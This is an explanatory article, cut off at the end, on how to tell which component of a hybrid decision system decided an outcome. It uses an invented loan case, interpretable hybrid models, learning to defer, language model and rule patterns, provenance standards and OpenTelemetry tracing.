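# Disclosing which component of a hybrid system actually made a decision

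## What a hybrid system is and what it means for one part to decide

A hybrid system combines several kinds of parts to produce its outputs. A lender, for instance, might look up an applicant's income in a database, enter it into a statistical model, compare the model's score with a fixed limit, and pass some applications to an employee. The applicant sees only the final result and may find it hard to learn which part decided it. The lender may find it hard too, partly because "decided" has more than one meaning.

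Each part that takes an input and passes on an output is a component, and a human reviewer counts as one. Engineers mostly use a narrower definition. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, defined a compound AI system as one that handles AI tasks with multiple interacting components, such as several calls to a model, a search tool or a program that runs code. They contrasted this with a model on its own, which is a statistical object that predicts, say, the next word of a text. Compound systems were already common then. Their colleagues at the software company Databricks found that 60% of applications built on large language models used some form of document lookup, and 30% chained several steps. According to the survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), people in the field often use "compound AI system" interchangeably with "multi-agent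 system" and "language model pipeline". Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, uses "hybrid" only for a learned model joined to fixed business rules, and calls this the most common design in working systems that make risk decisions. None of these definitions mentions people, but they have to be included when asking who decided.

### Four kinds of component, and a router

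A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from written instructions. Desktop Underwriter, the automated system that US lenders use to check mortgages they hope to sell to the mortgage company Fannie Mae, contains one. The model sorts applications by the risk that the borrower will fall behind on payments, and Fannie Mae estimated it from millions of past mortgages, according to the company's 2017 note *Desktop Underwriter Version 10.1*.

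A rule is a condition that somebody fixed in advance. For example, Fannie Mae's *Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2022) caps a borrower's monthly debts at 50% of monthly income for loans that go through the same system.

Retrieval fetches a document or record for other components to use. Under Fannie Mae's *DU Validation Service* (2025), the record can be a vendor's report on the borrower's pay, taken from a database of figures that employers supply.

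A human reviewer looks at a case and can keep or change a result. In German breast cancer screening, some radiologists work with software that alerts them when they have marked a mammogram as normal but the software rates it as highly suspicious. The radiologist then accepts or rejects the alert, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

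The router joins these parts by choosing which component handles a case next. It can be a line of ordinary code or a model. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) says the surrounding control logic also chooses what context each component receives and how to combine their results. A router is easy to overlook because it need not give a verdict on the case, but its choice can affect the result. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial, software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. A second radiologist may find what the first missed.

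In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) describe a hybrid recruitment tool that they examined for a municipality considering whether to adopt it. The tool interviews candidates by chat and scores their answers with a mixture of rules and language models. It sends a minority of candidates to human evaluators instead, and nobody gets both kinds of score. The documentation explains how the tool chooses the scoring method, but a recruiter who opens a candidate's scores can't tell which method produced them. This matters because the two kinds of score don't mean quite the same thing. A human evaluator lets earlier answers influence how they interpret later ones, while the automated scoring treats each answer separately.

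### An invented loan case

The following case is invented. A lender uses all four kinds of component, and one application goes through them like this:

1. A retrieval step supplies the applicant's income record. The record is out of date.
2. A learned model reads the record with the rest of the application and gives a default risk, the estimated probability that she will fail to repay, of 0.31.
3. A rule proposes refusal for any risk above 0.30, and so proposes refusal here.
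4. A router sends every case between 0.25 and 0.35 to a reviewer, and this one falls inside the band.
5. The reviewer confirms the refusal.

With the correct record, the risk would have been 0.24. The rule would have proposed approval, the router would not have sent the file to a person, and the applicant would have received her loan.

The layout is fairly ordinary. Desktop Underwriter also runs a statistical model, a risk threshold and a set of separate rules in sequence, and lets the lender assess some failures by hand. Income matters there too. Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists the debt-to-income ratio among the factors the system weighs, and a high ratio hurts an application most when other high-risk factors are present. Unlike the invented lender, Fannie Mae doesn't let the vendor's report replace the income figure that a lender entered, and it requires the lender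 to investigate any conflict between the two.

Every component in the invented loan case did its job except the retrieval step. The model scored the income it received, 0.31 is above 0.30, and the router applied its band correctly, so a log of the five steps would show no error. Solozobov describes the opposite error in fraud detection, where stale data cause a transaction that should score 0.85 to score 0.62 and fall below the threshold for review. The log accurately records what the system received, but not what it should have received. In the loan case, the stale record raises the score into the band that a person reviews, so someone had a chance to catch the error. How good that chance was depends on details like whether the reviewer's screen shows the date of the income record.

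### Three questions inside "decided"

In the loan case, the reviewer was the last component to act, and the order of events is enough to establish that. This holds only for this application. The same lender refuses an applicant with a risk of 0.40 without showing the file to anyone, so in that case the rule's proposal is the last step that affects the result.

In one of three recruitment arrangements that Brännström and colleagues modelled, the tool ranks the candidates and a threshold cuts off the lower part of the list before any human assesses them. The hiring manager then makes the final selection from those who are left. The statement "A person makes the final decision" is therefore true for the candidates who are hired, but not for those below the threshold.

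To find which component changed the outcome, one has to ask what would have happened if a component had behaved differently. In the invented case, the loan would have been approved if the retrieval step had returned the right record. But the reviewer also passes the test, since he could have overturned the proposal and approved the loan. The rule is less clear. With a limit of 0.32 it would have proposed approval, but the file would still have gone to the reviewer, and nobody knows what he would have decided. The test can therefore pick out several components at once, a difficulty that formal causal measures try to handle. Singling out the record requires a further judgement, that the record was wrong and the limit of 0.30 wasn't. Someone who thinks 0.30 is too strict for this kind of loan could reasonably point to the rule instead.

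Only a person or an organisation can answer for the refusal, and most components are neither. The natural candidate is the lender, which chose the source of the income records, set the limit and the band, and employs the reviewer. Responsibility within the lender is less clear. Solozobov points out that in hybrid systems the data science team owns the model's performance while business or compliance staff own the rules, and that neither may fully understand what happens where the two meet. The loan case, at 0.01 above the limit, fell where the model and the rules meet.

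Responsibility can also shift without any change in the computation. A lender that sells a loan to Fannie Mae makes formal promises about it and is responsible if, for example, the borrower's income turns out to be wrong. When a vendor's report supports the income figure, Fannie Mae may release the lender from enforcement of the promise about income, which can change who pays for a mistake. The report doesn't affect Desktop Underwriter's recommendation, which is computed from the lender's own figure.

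### The AI, the rule or a person

If the applicant calls to ask who refused her, three members of staff could give her three different answers, each of them defensible.

There is a case for saying that the AI decided, because the model was the only automated component that weighed her application as a whole. The later steps only compared its score with a threshold and checked the result, and the check may not have been very independent. Brännström and colleagues argue that when recruiters meet over an AI ranking without having scored the candidates themselves, accepting the ranking takes no effort, while overriding it means reading each candidate's answers. They base this on the design of the process and didn't measure the effect, but a loan reviewer who opens a file already marked for refusal is in much the same position. On the other hand, the model only estimated a default risk of 0.31,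 and another lender might accept a 69% chance of repayment.

One answer is that the rule decided, because the score of 0.31 led to a proposed refusal only because someone at the lender had set the cutoff at 0.30. Fannie Mae's 2017 note gives a clear example from lending of a rule changing the outcome. Its illustrative borrower, Loan A, had debts at 48% of income and enough savings to cover six months of payments. The statistical model approved Loan A under both the old and new versions of Desktop Underwriter. But the old version also had a rule requiring twelve months of savings from borrowers with debts between 45% and 50% of income, which made the loan ineligible. The new version dropped that rule, so the loan became eligible.

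The borrower for Loan D in the same note also had debts at 48% of income, but had a smaller down payment, a weaker credit history and almost no savings. Under the old version, the model approved the loan and the rules blocked it. Under the new version, the rules no longer blocked it, but Fannie Mae had re-estimated the model, and the model now did. Fannie Mae wouldn't take the loan on the system's recommendation under either version, so someone who saw only that result would think nothing had changed. The lender would notice, because the remedies differ. If the loan fails the rules, the lender can fix the shortfall or use a specially negotiated contract to get round it. If the loan fails on risk, the lender may be able to assess it by hand and deliver it on that basis.

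One answer is that a person decided. The refusal was only a proposal until the reviewer confirmed it, and he could have asked for a recent payslip instead. Reviewers do overrule machines. In the German screening study, radiologists saw the software's alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, a little under half, which suggests that their review was more than a formality.

The same figures show how little the last action reveals about what changed the outcome. Doctors confirmed 204 cancers among the accepted alerts, all in examinations where a radiologist had first found nothing suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues explain that two radiologists read every examination independently, and a suspicion from either one is enough to bring the case before a panel. The second reader would presumably have led to some of the 204 being found even without the alert. The loan reviewer's file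 reveals even less, since a confirmation looks the same whether he spent twenty minutes on it or five seconds.

Builders of hybrid systems often specify in the design which part decides. *CredWise* (2026) presents a credit-risk system that produces a package of evidence for human review and is designed not to make the final lending decision. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe a design in which rules handle the cases they cover and a person gets the rest, along with a language model's assessment that "decides nothing". Both descriptions are right about who acts last, but the person reads the assessment and may well act differently because of it.

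In the loan case, we have as much reason to say that the retrieval step changed the outcome as to say that any other component did, even though nobody on the telephone would say "the income database decided".

### Who is asking

Brännström and colleagues treat transparency as a relation between a system and a person with particular questions, so the same system can be transparent to a manager and opaque to a candidate. They collected examples of such questions about recruitment, and questions about the loan case can be sorted in a similar way.

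The applicant wants to know what would have changed her result. The useful answer for her is the income record, because she can correct it. If the lender tells her only that a member of staff confirmed the refusal, that is true but misleading, and she will write a letter about how reliable she is instead of sending a payslip.

Once an engineer at the lender knows the record was old, she still has to find out whether the supplier was late or the system kept a saved copy for too long, and how many other applicants got stale figures the same week. For that she needs the values at every hand-off, where one component passes the case to the next, in the right order. Raising the limit to 0.32 might well get this applicant her loan, but it wouldn't fix the fault for later applicants.

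A regulator starts with the party that is accountable, and usually cares more about the pattern across cases than about any single case. It asks how many files reviewers see and how often they depart from the proposal. Separate legal tests determine whether a confirmation like this one counts as human involvement at all. Brännström and colleagues have an appeals assessor ask, among other things, whether staff followed the designed procedure. In this case staff did follow it, and the applicant still lost a loan she should have had.

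The appeals assessor in the recruitment study has an even harder task. The researchers imagine a candidate who gave hostile replies to two early questions and scored zero on them, then showed high competence in the next sixteen but still scored low. The assessor can tell that something is wrong, because the automated scoring treats each answer separately, but can't tell whether the automated scoring produced these scores. A human evaluator put off by the early replies would explain the pattern. So would a fault in one of the models, which the municipality would have to fix in a different place.

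## Systems built so that the deciding part is known

The lender in the invented case could have answered the applicant more easily if a single component had handled her application. Some designers build hybrid systems that send each case to one component and let its answer stand, so disclosing which one acted takes a single label, such as "rules" or "model".

### Rules first, and a black box for the rest

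An early design of this kind dates from 2018 and 2019. Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, started from an organisation that already has a black box, meaning a model whose workings people can't follow, and whose black box is more accurate than any simpler model. Wang proposed replacing it only on the cases where it is overkill. In a hospital, similarly, a nurse or junior doctor can diagnose a patient with textbook symptoms, while irregular cases go to more experienced doctors. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, developed the idea further. Their rule-based system handles each case in this order:

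1. It compares the case with a set of positive rules. If any of them matches, the output is "yes".
2. If none matches, it compares the case with a set of negative rules. If any of those matches, the output is "no".
3. If no rule matches at all, the case goes to the black box, which supplies the output.

In Wang's heart disease example, one positive rule covers patients under 35 with a maximum heart rate of at least 178, and another covers some patients with high cholesterol. The negative rule covers patients over 40 whose chest pain is not of a particular type. A 37-year-old with low cholesterol matches none of these rules, so the black box makes the prediction.

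Wang and Lin define the transparency of such a system as the share of cases that the interpretable part, the rules, processes. This is E = |Dᵢ| / |D|, where D is the set of all cases and Dᵢ is the set the rules process. Transparency is 1 if the rules process every case and 0 if a black box does. It describes the system over many cases, while each person's own decision is either fully readable or not readable at all.

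Training looks for the rules that give the lowest value of

Λ = ℓ + α₁Ω − α₂E

where ℓ is the share of cases the whole system gets wrong, Ω is the number of conditions in the rules, and E is transparency. The builder chooses the weights α₁ and α₂, which set how much error is worth accepting for shorter rules and wider coverage. Suppose α₁ is 0.01 and α₂ is 0.1. A rule with two conditions that covers a further 30% of cases adds 0.02 and takes off 0.03, so it is worth having only if it raises the error rate by less than one percentage point. The search begins with no rules and adds or removes them one at a time. It leaves the black box alone and needs only its predictions, so the black box's owner can keep everything else secret. The label "black box" can therefore be accurate and still explain nothing.

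Wang and Lin tested the design on four structured datasets, among others. On census data, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, two rules handled 71.6% of the test cases. The whole system was right on 85.0% of all test cases, compared with 85.6% for its black box alone. On a survey of children's exposure to violence, used to predict delinquency, rules handled 80.0% of cases and the system's accuracy was 90.6%, about the same as the black box's 90.4%. On data about shopping coupons and police stops, accuracy fell steadily as the interpretable part handled more cases.

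An ordinary decision tree matched the hybrid's score of 85.0% on the census data, and people can read a small tree for every case, not just for 71.6% of them. The hybrid's advantage is that it has only two rules to read. The coupon data are a stronger reason to keep a black box, since the best black box scored 77.4% and the best simple model 67.8%.

The census model also has no positive rules, so its rules can only predict a low income, and every prediction of a high income comes from the black box. A lender that screened applicants with a model like that could explain most of its refusals but none of its approvals.

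In 2020 Pan and colleagues built these systems with ordered lists of rules and trained them for good accuracy across the whole range of transparency, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) showed that the randomness in both earlier searches kept builders from reliably reaching a chosen level of transparency. Their method lets builders control transparency directly and certifies that the interpretable part is optimal. One version fits the rules around a finished black box, as Wang and Lin did, and the other fits the rules first and then trains a black box to specialise in the remaining cases.

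Ferry and colleagues also drew four toy hybrids that give the same output for every case but divide the cases differently between the two parts. So nobody can work out from the outputs alone which part decided a case, and the system has to supply that label.

A correct label identifies the component that acted, but not whether the other component would have decided differently. Wang looked for cases where rules do about as well as the black box, so the black box would presumably have given the same answer on many of them. An overseer could check by running the black box on a case the rules had handled. This works less well if the black box specialises in other cases, because the case would then fall outside the area it learned best.

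In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) compared demographic groups by the share of each group's cases that went to the interpretable part. They found substantial gaps when both parts were in active use. Simple constraints during training reduced the gaps significantly, with little effect on accuracy.

### Learning to defer, and whether the router decides

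In learning to defer, a model keeps the cases it can handle and a router sends the others to a person or a better model. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues, who presented it in 2018 as a way for people and models working together to be more accurate and fairer. The builder often sets a coverage target, such as 90%, so the model keeps about nine cases in ten.

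The router can be a threshold on the model's confidence or a separately trained model. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) distinguishes systems with a separate function for deferral from those that build deferral into the model's own scores. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) takes the second approach. Its model learns to answer "yes", "no" or "TBD", the last for cases with too little evidence, so the model is also a large part of the router. The builder can add confidence thresholds.

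There is a good argument that the router is sometimes the real decider. If the model would refuse an application and the person would approve it, the result depends entirely on where the router sends the file. The router therefore changes the outcome exactly when the model and the person would disagree. An overseer can find some of these cases at little cost by running the model on every file that went to a person, but finding the rest means paying people to review files that the model kept.

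This argument assumes that the person would answer the same way whatever else the router sent them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that. The paper first shows that routers tend to send people too many cases of whichever kind is rare in the training data. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images. At 90% coverage, three standard methods deferred about 10% of all images but between 38% and 48% of that class.

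Next, 226 people each sorted 150 galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some people got an even mix and others got 90% of one kind, with all images drawn from the same two pools. People correctly identified 72% of the smooth galaxies in the even mix, 62% when smooth galaxies made up 90% of the images, and 79% when they made up 10%. The results for non-smooth galaxies showed a similar pattern. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but accuracy on each kind of galaxy depended significantly on which kind was in the majority.

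Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt their answers after giving the same one many times in a row, though the researchers call this analysis exploratory. The participants were not experts, and the researchers set the proportions themselves, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a hospital or a bank. The label "a person decided" would be true of every one of these answers, but it would omit the influence of the mix of cases. As one remedy, the researchers suggest telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed.

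A single label is more clearly inadequate when the router has a third option. The router in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) can leave a case to the model, give it to an expert, or give it to an expert along with guidance from the AI. With the third option, the expert makes the final decision, but the model may have changed the expert's mind. A useful disclosure would at least distinguish decisions a person made alone from those made after seeing the model's advice.

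### Language models coupled with rules

Language models usually do only part of the work on a case, such as reading a document or wording a question, and rules do the rest. The October 2026 guide by Handschuh and colleagues describes thirteen patterns for dividing the work, and one of its fixed principles is that "rules decide". In all thirteen, the rules call the model, and its answer comes back as a dated record that the rules then read.

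A rule that acts last may only pass on the model's output, so labelling every result as the rule's decision could be misleading. The guide doesn't rank its patterns by how easily the deciding component can be identified, so the last column below is inferred from its descriptions.

| Pattern | Division of work | Does the record identify the deciding component? |
|---|---|---|
| Model as Sensor | The model reads a document and proposes facts with quotes; rules accept or reject them | Partly. A rule acts last, but a plausible misreading can pass its checks |
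| Model as Author | The model drafts a rule, a checker tests it, and a person adopts it | Yes. The person adopts the rule, which then decides later cases |
| Model as Translator | The model turns a question into a formal request, and the rules' answer into prose | Yes, the rules, though perhaps on a mistranslated question |
| Model Selects, Rules Write | The model picks numbered passages; rules print them word for word | Yes. The model made the selection and the source supplied the words |
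| Model Proposes, Rules Dispose | The model proposes an action; rules admit or refuse it | Yes for refusals. An admitted action needed both |
| Rules Steer the Model | Rules choose each question; one model words it and another judges the reply | Partly. The rules' next step depends on the judge's verdict |
| Critique and Repair | Rules identify a fault in the model's reply and have it try again | Partly. The record keeps both replies, but the final one needs the model and the check |
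| Division by Competence | Rules decide what they cover; a person gets the rest, with a note from the model | Yes, though the note may sway the person |
| Fail-Safe Union | Rules and a model each give a verdict, and the strictest one wins | Usually, in a field made for the purpose |
| Model as Hypothesis Generator | The model suggests causes, rules eliminate some, and a person answers questions about the rest | Yes, the rule or the person |
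| Model as Critic of the Rules | The model comments on a rule change; a reviewer deals with the comments | Yes, the reviewer, or the approval rule if there are no comments |
| Rules Teach the Model | Rules supply examples and grade the model's answers | Only as "the model". The rules' influence on a given answer is hard to see |
| Rule-Governed Memory | Rules select the remembered statements that the model may use and must cite | Partly. The record shows what it saw and cited, not what made the difference |

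Fail-Safe Union comes closest to automatic disclosure, because the program fills in a field called "decidedBy". In the guide's example, a payment desk can release, hold or block a transfer. Rules hold anything above 5,000, and a model reads the stated purpose. One transfer is for 8,400, and its purpose line urges the clerk to pay today and not call back. If the model also answers "hold", the field names both sources, even though either one alone would have held the payment. The field is less reliable when the call to the model fails, because the program then enters "hold" under the model's name. For a small payment that the rules would release, the field therefore names the model even though it never read the payment.

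The best evidence in the guide concerns Rules Steer the Model. Handschuh and colleagues fixed the design and the criteria before running the tests, which used synthetic intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions. The hybrid decided all 770 runs correctly. A language model that applied the same rules itself did about as well in interviews of up to 48 questions, with at least 58 of 60 correct. It got 39 of 60 right at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. Of its 50 errors at those two lengths, 45 were unsafe.

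A separate test on telephone triage, with 14 simulated callers, shows why it helps to know which component went wrong. The model alone was right in 274 of 280 runs, while the hybrid was right in only 243. The researchers read the hybrid's recorded verdicts and reasons and traced its errors to a single cause in the model that judges callers' replies. After they corrected it, the hybrid got 278 of 280 right, and 199 of 200 with new callers.

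The patterns with the clearest labels have weaker evidence. No measurement isolates the effect of Division by Competence. The figures for Fail-Safe Union come from hackathon entries that the researchers didn't rerun. In one entry, an agent processed 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which it should have refused. The model alone paid 178 of those, code checks alone paid 89, and the union of the two paid none. In an earlier blind test, the union paid 29 of 600.

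Code outside the pattern can also make labels wrong. The guide calls one such fault a Silent Rule Override. In a comparison system built for the hackathon, the surrounding program edited the judging model's verdict before passing it to the rules. It changed some "unclear" verdicts to a definite answer, and recorded "yes" when it couldn't reach the model. The rules then used the edited verdict, and only a note in the reason text showed the change. Anyone who read the rules' proof would have credited the model with an answer that the surrounding program had supplied.

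### When the components blend

Solozobov, writing in April 2026, gives an example in which it would be false to attribute a decision to one component. A model scores a transaction at 0.72 for fraud risk. A rule sends transactions to review at 0.75, so this one passes, and it later proves fraudulent. Either a score of 0.76 or a threshold of 0.70 would have sent it to a reviewer. An investigator therefore has to ask whether the score was right and whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for that type of transaction. Answering both questions requires the score, the threshold and the reasons for the threshold, but the model's part and the rule's part are often logged in different subsystems.

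Wang and Lin also built a version of their hybrid in which a linear model scores each case by adding up its weighted features. A score above the upper threshold gives "yes", a score below the lower one gives "no", and anything in between goes to the black box. In one model for the census data, the thresholds were 1.98 and 0.70, and the linear part handled 39.0% of cases. A single label works for this version because training sets the weights and thresholds together, so it is natural to count them as one component. In the fraud example, however, one team owns the model and another owns the rule, and each will want to know which of them made the mistake. Whether a single label is enough therefore depends partly on where one draws the lines between components.

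Written rules make a system's decisions easier to reconstruct. Solozobov rated four kinds of system by how many of six types of evidence they produce without extra logging. Systems made only of rules produce five, models combined with rules three, models with a human reviewer one, and systems of several cooperating AI agents none. These are one author's ratings of designs, not measurements of working systems. Still, it is plausible that models combined with rules rank above models with a human reviewer, because anyone can look up a threshold of 0.75, while a reviewer's reasons for stepping in may never be recorded.

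A decision made by weighted average is even harder to attribute to one component. *MoRE-LLM* (2025) combines a set of rules with a black-box model using a gate, a model that weights the two for each case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the black box scores a case at 0.70, the rules score it at 0.30, and the gate gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.54, which is a "yes" if the threshold is 0.50. If the gate had swapped the weights, the average would have been 0.46 and the answer "no". A lower score from either component could also have changed the answer to "no".

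A builder who wants to label the deciding component accurately can have the gate give all the weight to one component, an option *MoRE-LLM* includes. This can change the answer. If the black box scores a case at 0.55 and the rules score it at 0.20, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give an average of 0.41 and a "no", while putting all the weight on the black box gives 0.55 and a "yes".

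## Recording each step of a decision

A label naming one component is of little use when several shaped the decision. The lender can instead store what each component received and passed on, so that someone can retrace the decision later. Such a record is called provenance.

### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, adopted a general model of provenance in 2013. Its editors, Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, build every record from three types of thing:

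- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea.
- An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does.

Seven relations connect them, and all seven occur in the loan case.

| Relation | Meaning | Example from the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | An activity begins to use an entity | The scoring step uses the income record |
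| Generation | An activity finishes producing an entity | The scoring step produces the risk of 0.31 |
| Communication | One activity uses something that another produced | The rule check uses the result of the scoring step |
| Derivation | One entity comes from another | The risk of 0.31 comes partly from the income record |
| Attribution | An agent is responsible for an entity | The supplier is responsible for the income record |
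| Association | An agent has a role in an activity | The reviewer has a role in the review |
| Delegation | One agent acts for another, which keeps some responsibility | The reviewer acts for the lender |

Moreau and Missier note that a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge may count as two entities, because their fixed aspects differ. Likewise, the applicant's income record from last year and her record from this month are two entities. A log that only mentions "the income record" would hide the fault that lost her the loan.

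Using an input doesn't prove that the output was derived from it. A painter may mix some paint and never put it on the canvas, and most people wouldn't say that the painting came from that paint. The model requires a chain of usage and generation for any derivation, but it doesn't specify how to establish the rest of the claim. A log can therefore show that the scoring step used the income record, but showing that the record changed the score requires a separate test. The order of events can rule out some influences. For example, if the applicant's new payslip arrived after the refusal, it can't have affected that decision.

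Software can also be an agent, as in Moreau and Missier's example of a grammar checker that takes part in preparing a document. This is a looser idea of responsibility than a court would use, so a list of agents doesn't settle who must answer for a refusal. Recording delegation helps more. In another of their examples, a student publishes a web page about a university department. It may matter a lot that the department asked for the page, even if it doesn't matter which student published it. Similarly, the loan applicant probably cares less about which employee confirmed her refusal than about the lender's instructions to him.

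A record can also identify the plan that an agent meant to follow. A plan is an entity with its own provenance. If the lender treats its limit of 0.30 as part of a plan, an investigator can use the record to find out who chose the limit and when.

### Following data between organisations

In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) apply these methods to decisions that pass through several organisations' systems. They use "decision provenance" to mean information about the inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision and its later effects. It covers choices people made when they designed a system as well as what happened when it ran. In one example, a system makes an automated decision from sensor readings, and that decision becomes the input to a second system, which moves a physical object. People usually lose sight of data when it crosses a boundary between two pieces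 of software or two organisations.

The later effects are easy to forget, because most investigations start from a bad result and work backward. If the lender trains its next model on past decisions, for example, an engineer also has to trace any refusals based on outdated income records forward into the training data.

In 2018 this was a proposal, and Singh and colleagues described the research it still needed. In *Towards an accountable Internet of Things*, a chapter about networks of connected devices, Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021) returned to the proposal and argued for keeping organisational records alongside the technical ones, such as why a company chose to process some kinds of data and how it checked the legal risks. Even a sparse record can help an investigator work out whom to ask, for example if it shows that one organisation used a second one's online service and fed the answer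 into a third one's system.

Norval and colleagues also say that a record should be relevant to the kind of accountability at issue, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to the people who will receive it. A single document is unlikely to meet all of these criteria for both an engineer and an applicant.

### The loan case's decision record

Here is a possible decision record for the invented loan case, with details that are also invented. The lender handled the application on 9 September 2026.

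| Time | Component and version | Input | Output or action | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Income lookup 3.2 | Applicant's reference number | Monthly income of 2,600 | Record dated 4 February 2025; lender saved its copy on 6 February 2025 |
| 10:02:12 | Risk model 7.1 | Application form and income of 2,600 | Default risk of 0.31 | Full list of input values |
| 10:02:12 | Refusal rule 14 | Default risk of 0.31 | Proposal to refuse | Limit in force: 0.30, which the credit committee set on 3 March 2026 |
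| 10:02:13 | Router 5 | Default risk of 0.31 | Hand-off to a reviewer | Band in force: 0.25 to 0.35 |
| 14:40:05 | Reviewer 118 | Screen with the risk, the proposal and the income figure, but no date for the income | Confirmation of the refusal | File open for 48 seconds; income record unopened; reason field blank |

The first row needs both dates. The income figure was 19 months old when the model used it, and the lender had saved its copy two days after the date on the record. The engineer can now ask the supplier whether it had a newer figure by September. If it did, the lender kept its copy too long; otherwise, the supplier was late.

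The record has to contain the limit itself, not just a pointer to the current setting. If the lender raised the limit to 0.32 in October, a record with only a pointer would show a refusal at 0.31 under a limit of 0.32, and an investigator would conclude that the rule had malfunctioned. The record also needs version numbers, because the engineer has to rerun version 7.1 to find out what the model would have done with the correct income. The lender therefore has to keep a working copy of that version.

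The last row is the hardest to fill in well. The reviewer saw an income figure with no date, so he had little chance of noticing the problem unless he opened the record, and he didn't. The 48 seconds are weaker evidence because they measure how long the file was open on his screen, and he might have spent that time reading carefully or talking to a colleague.

### How tracing works

Software companies already keep similar records, mostly to find faults and slow steps. The OpenTelemetry project defines a common format for them. A trace records one request as it moves through a system and consists of spans, each covering one operation. Every span has its own identifier, a start time, an end time and the identifier of its trace. It usually also has the identifier of the span that started it, so software can arrange the spans as a tree. The tree for an AI assistant might have the user's question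 at the top, two calls to a language model beneath it, and a database search beneath the first call.

The tree stays whole only if each program passes the identifiers to the next one. OpenTelemetry's *Help us stabilize environment variable context propagation* (2026) describes a program that starts a second one, which starts a third, which starts several tests. Without a shared way to pass on the identifiers, their spans can end up in separate traces. This could easily happen in the loan case too, because the reviewer opened the file more than four hours after the router passed it on, and probably in a different program. The lender would therefore have to store the trace identifier with the file.

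OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require the span for a model call to include the type of operation and the name of the provider. The span must also include the name of the requested model, if it is available. Including the name of the model that answered is only recommended, though it can differ from the model requested. In the conventions' examples, the request is for "gpt-4" and the answer comes from "gpt-4-0613". The provider's name can be wrong because several companies offer their models through the same interface, and the recording software may not be able to tell them apart.

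A document search gets its own span. Recording the search text and the results is optional, but each document in a recorded list of results should have at least an identifier and a relevance score. When a model uses a tool, such as a weather service, the span should include the tool's name. Recording the tool's input and output is optional.

AI companies are adopting the OpenTelemetry format. Anthropic introduced it for its developer platform in October 2026, according to the company's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026). *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) describes the feature as a public beta. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, a trace links each user prompt to the model requests and tool runs it triggers, but tracing is off by default.

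The conventions are unfinished. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that by 21 August they were still marked as in development and had no official release. Adding traces to an existing system also takes substantial engineering time for each new software framework, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the resulting code.

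### What a trace leaves out

A trace of the loan case could follow these conventions fully and still not show the fault. The span for the income lookup would contain the record's identifier and perhaps a relevance score of 0.95, but the conventions don't include the document's date, so the builder would have to think to add it.

The conventions list eight standard types of operation, including chatting with a model, retrieving documents and running a tool, but none for applying a fixed business rule or for review by a person. Builders may define their own types, and a careful lender would, but an auditor then has to learn each company's vocabulary. Software can record when a reviewer clicks, but it can't record the reviewer's reasons unless someone types them in, so the lender has to ask for them on the review screen. Even then, some reviewers will enter a stock phrase such as "agree with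 proposal" every time.

Outside services leave another gap in the trace. If the lender sends an application to a software company's model, the lender's trace records only a single span, containing what it sent and what it got back. During that span, the software company may have retrieved documents, called two other models and applied a safety filter, but the lender sees none of these steps unless the company shares its own spans.

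A supplier can also change a model without changing its name. The field for the model that answered is meant to show this, but it works only if the supplier reports an exact version. If the field contains the same general name in March and September, a reader can't tell from the trace that the lender used two different models.

People can overlook part of a trace even when it is complete. Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, a Chinese-language post for engineers, notes that different software packages still use different names for the same field. If an update changes a name, a dashboard that filters on the old one can omit some data without showing an error. Fngi recommends regularly checking how much of the data a dashboard covers.

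Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough to find slow steps, since a thousand traces show the pattern as well as a million do. But an applicant who wants to know about her own loan needs the trace of that decision, which may not have been kept.

### The recorder in an automated car

Cars with automated driving have a recorder that helps show whether the driver or the system made a decision. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate for long periods at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. While the system is on, it drives in place of the driver, who can override it at any time. The system can also ask the driver to take over, which the regulation calls a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the system performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre",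 such as stopping the car.

Every such car must have a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). The regulation defines it by its purpose, which is to let people determine how the system and the driver interacted. It stores an entry for each of these events:

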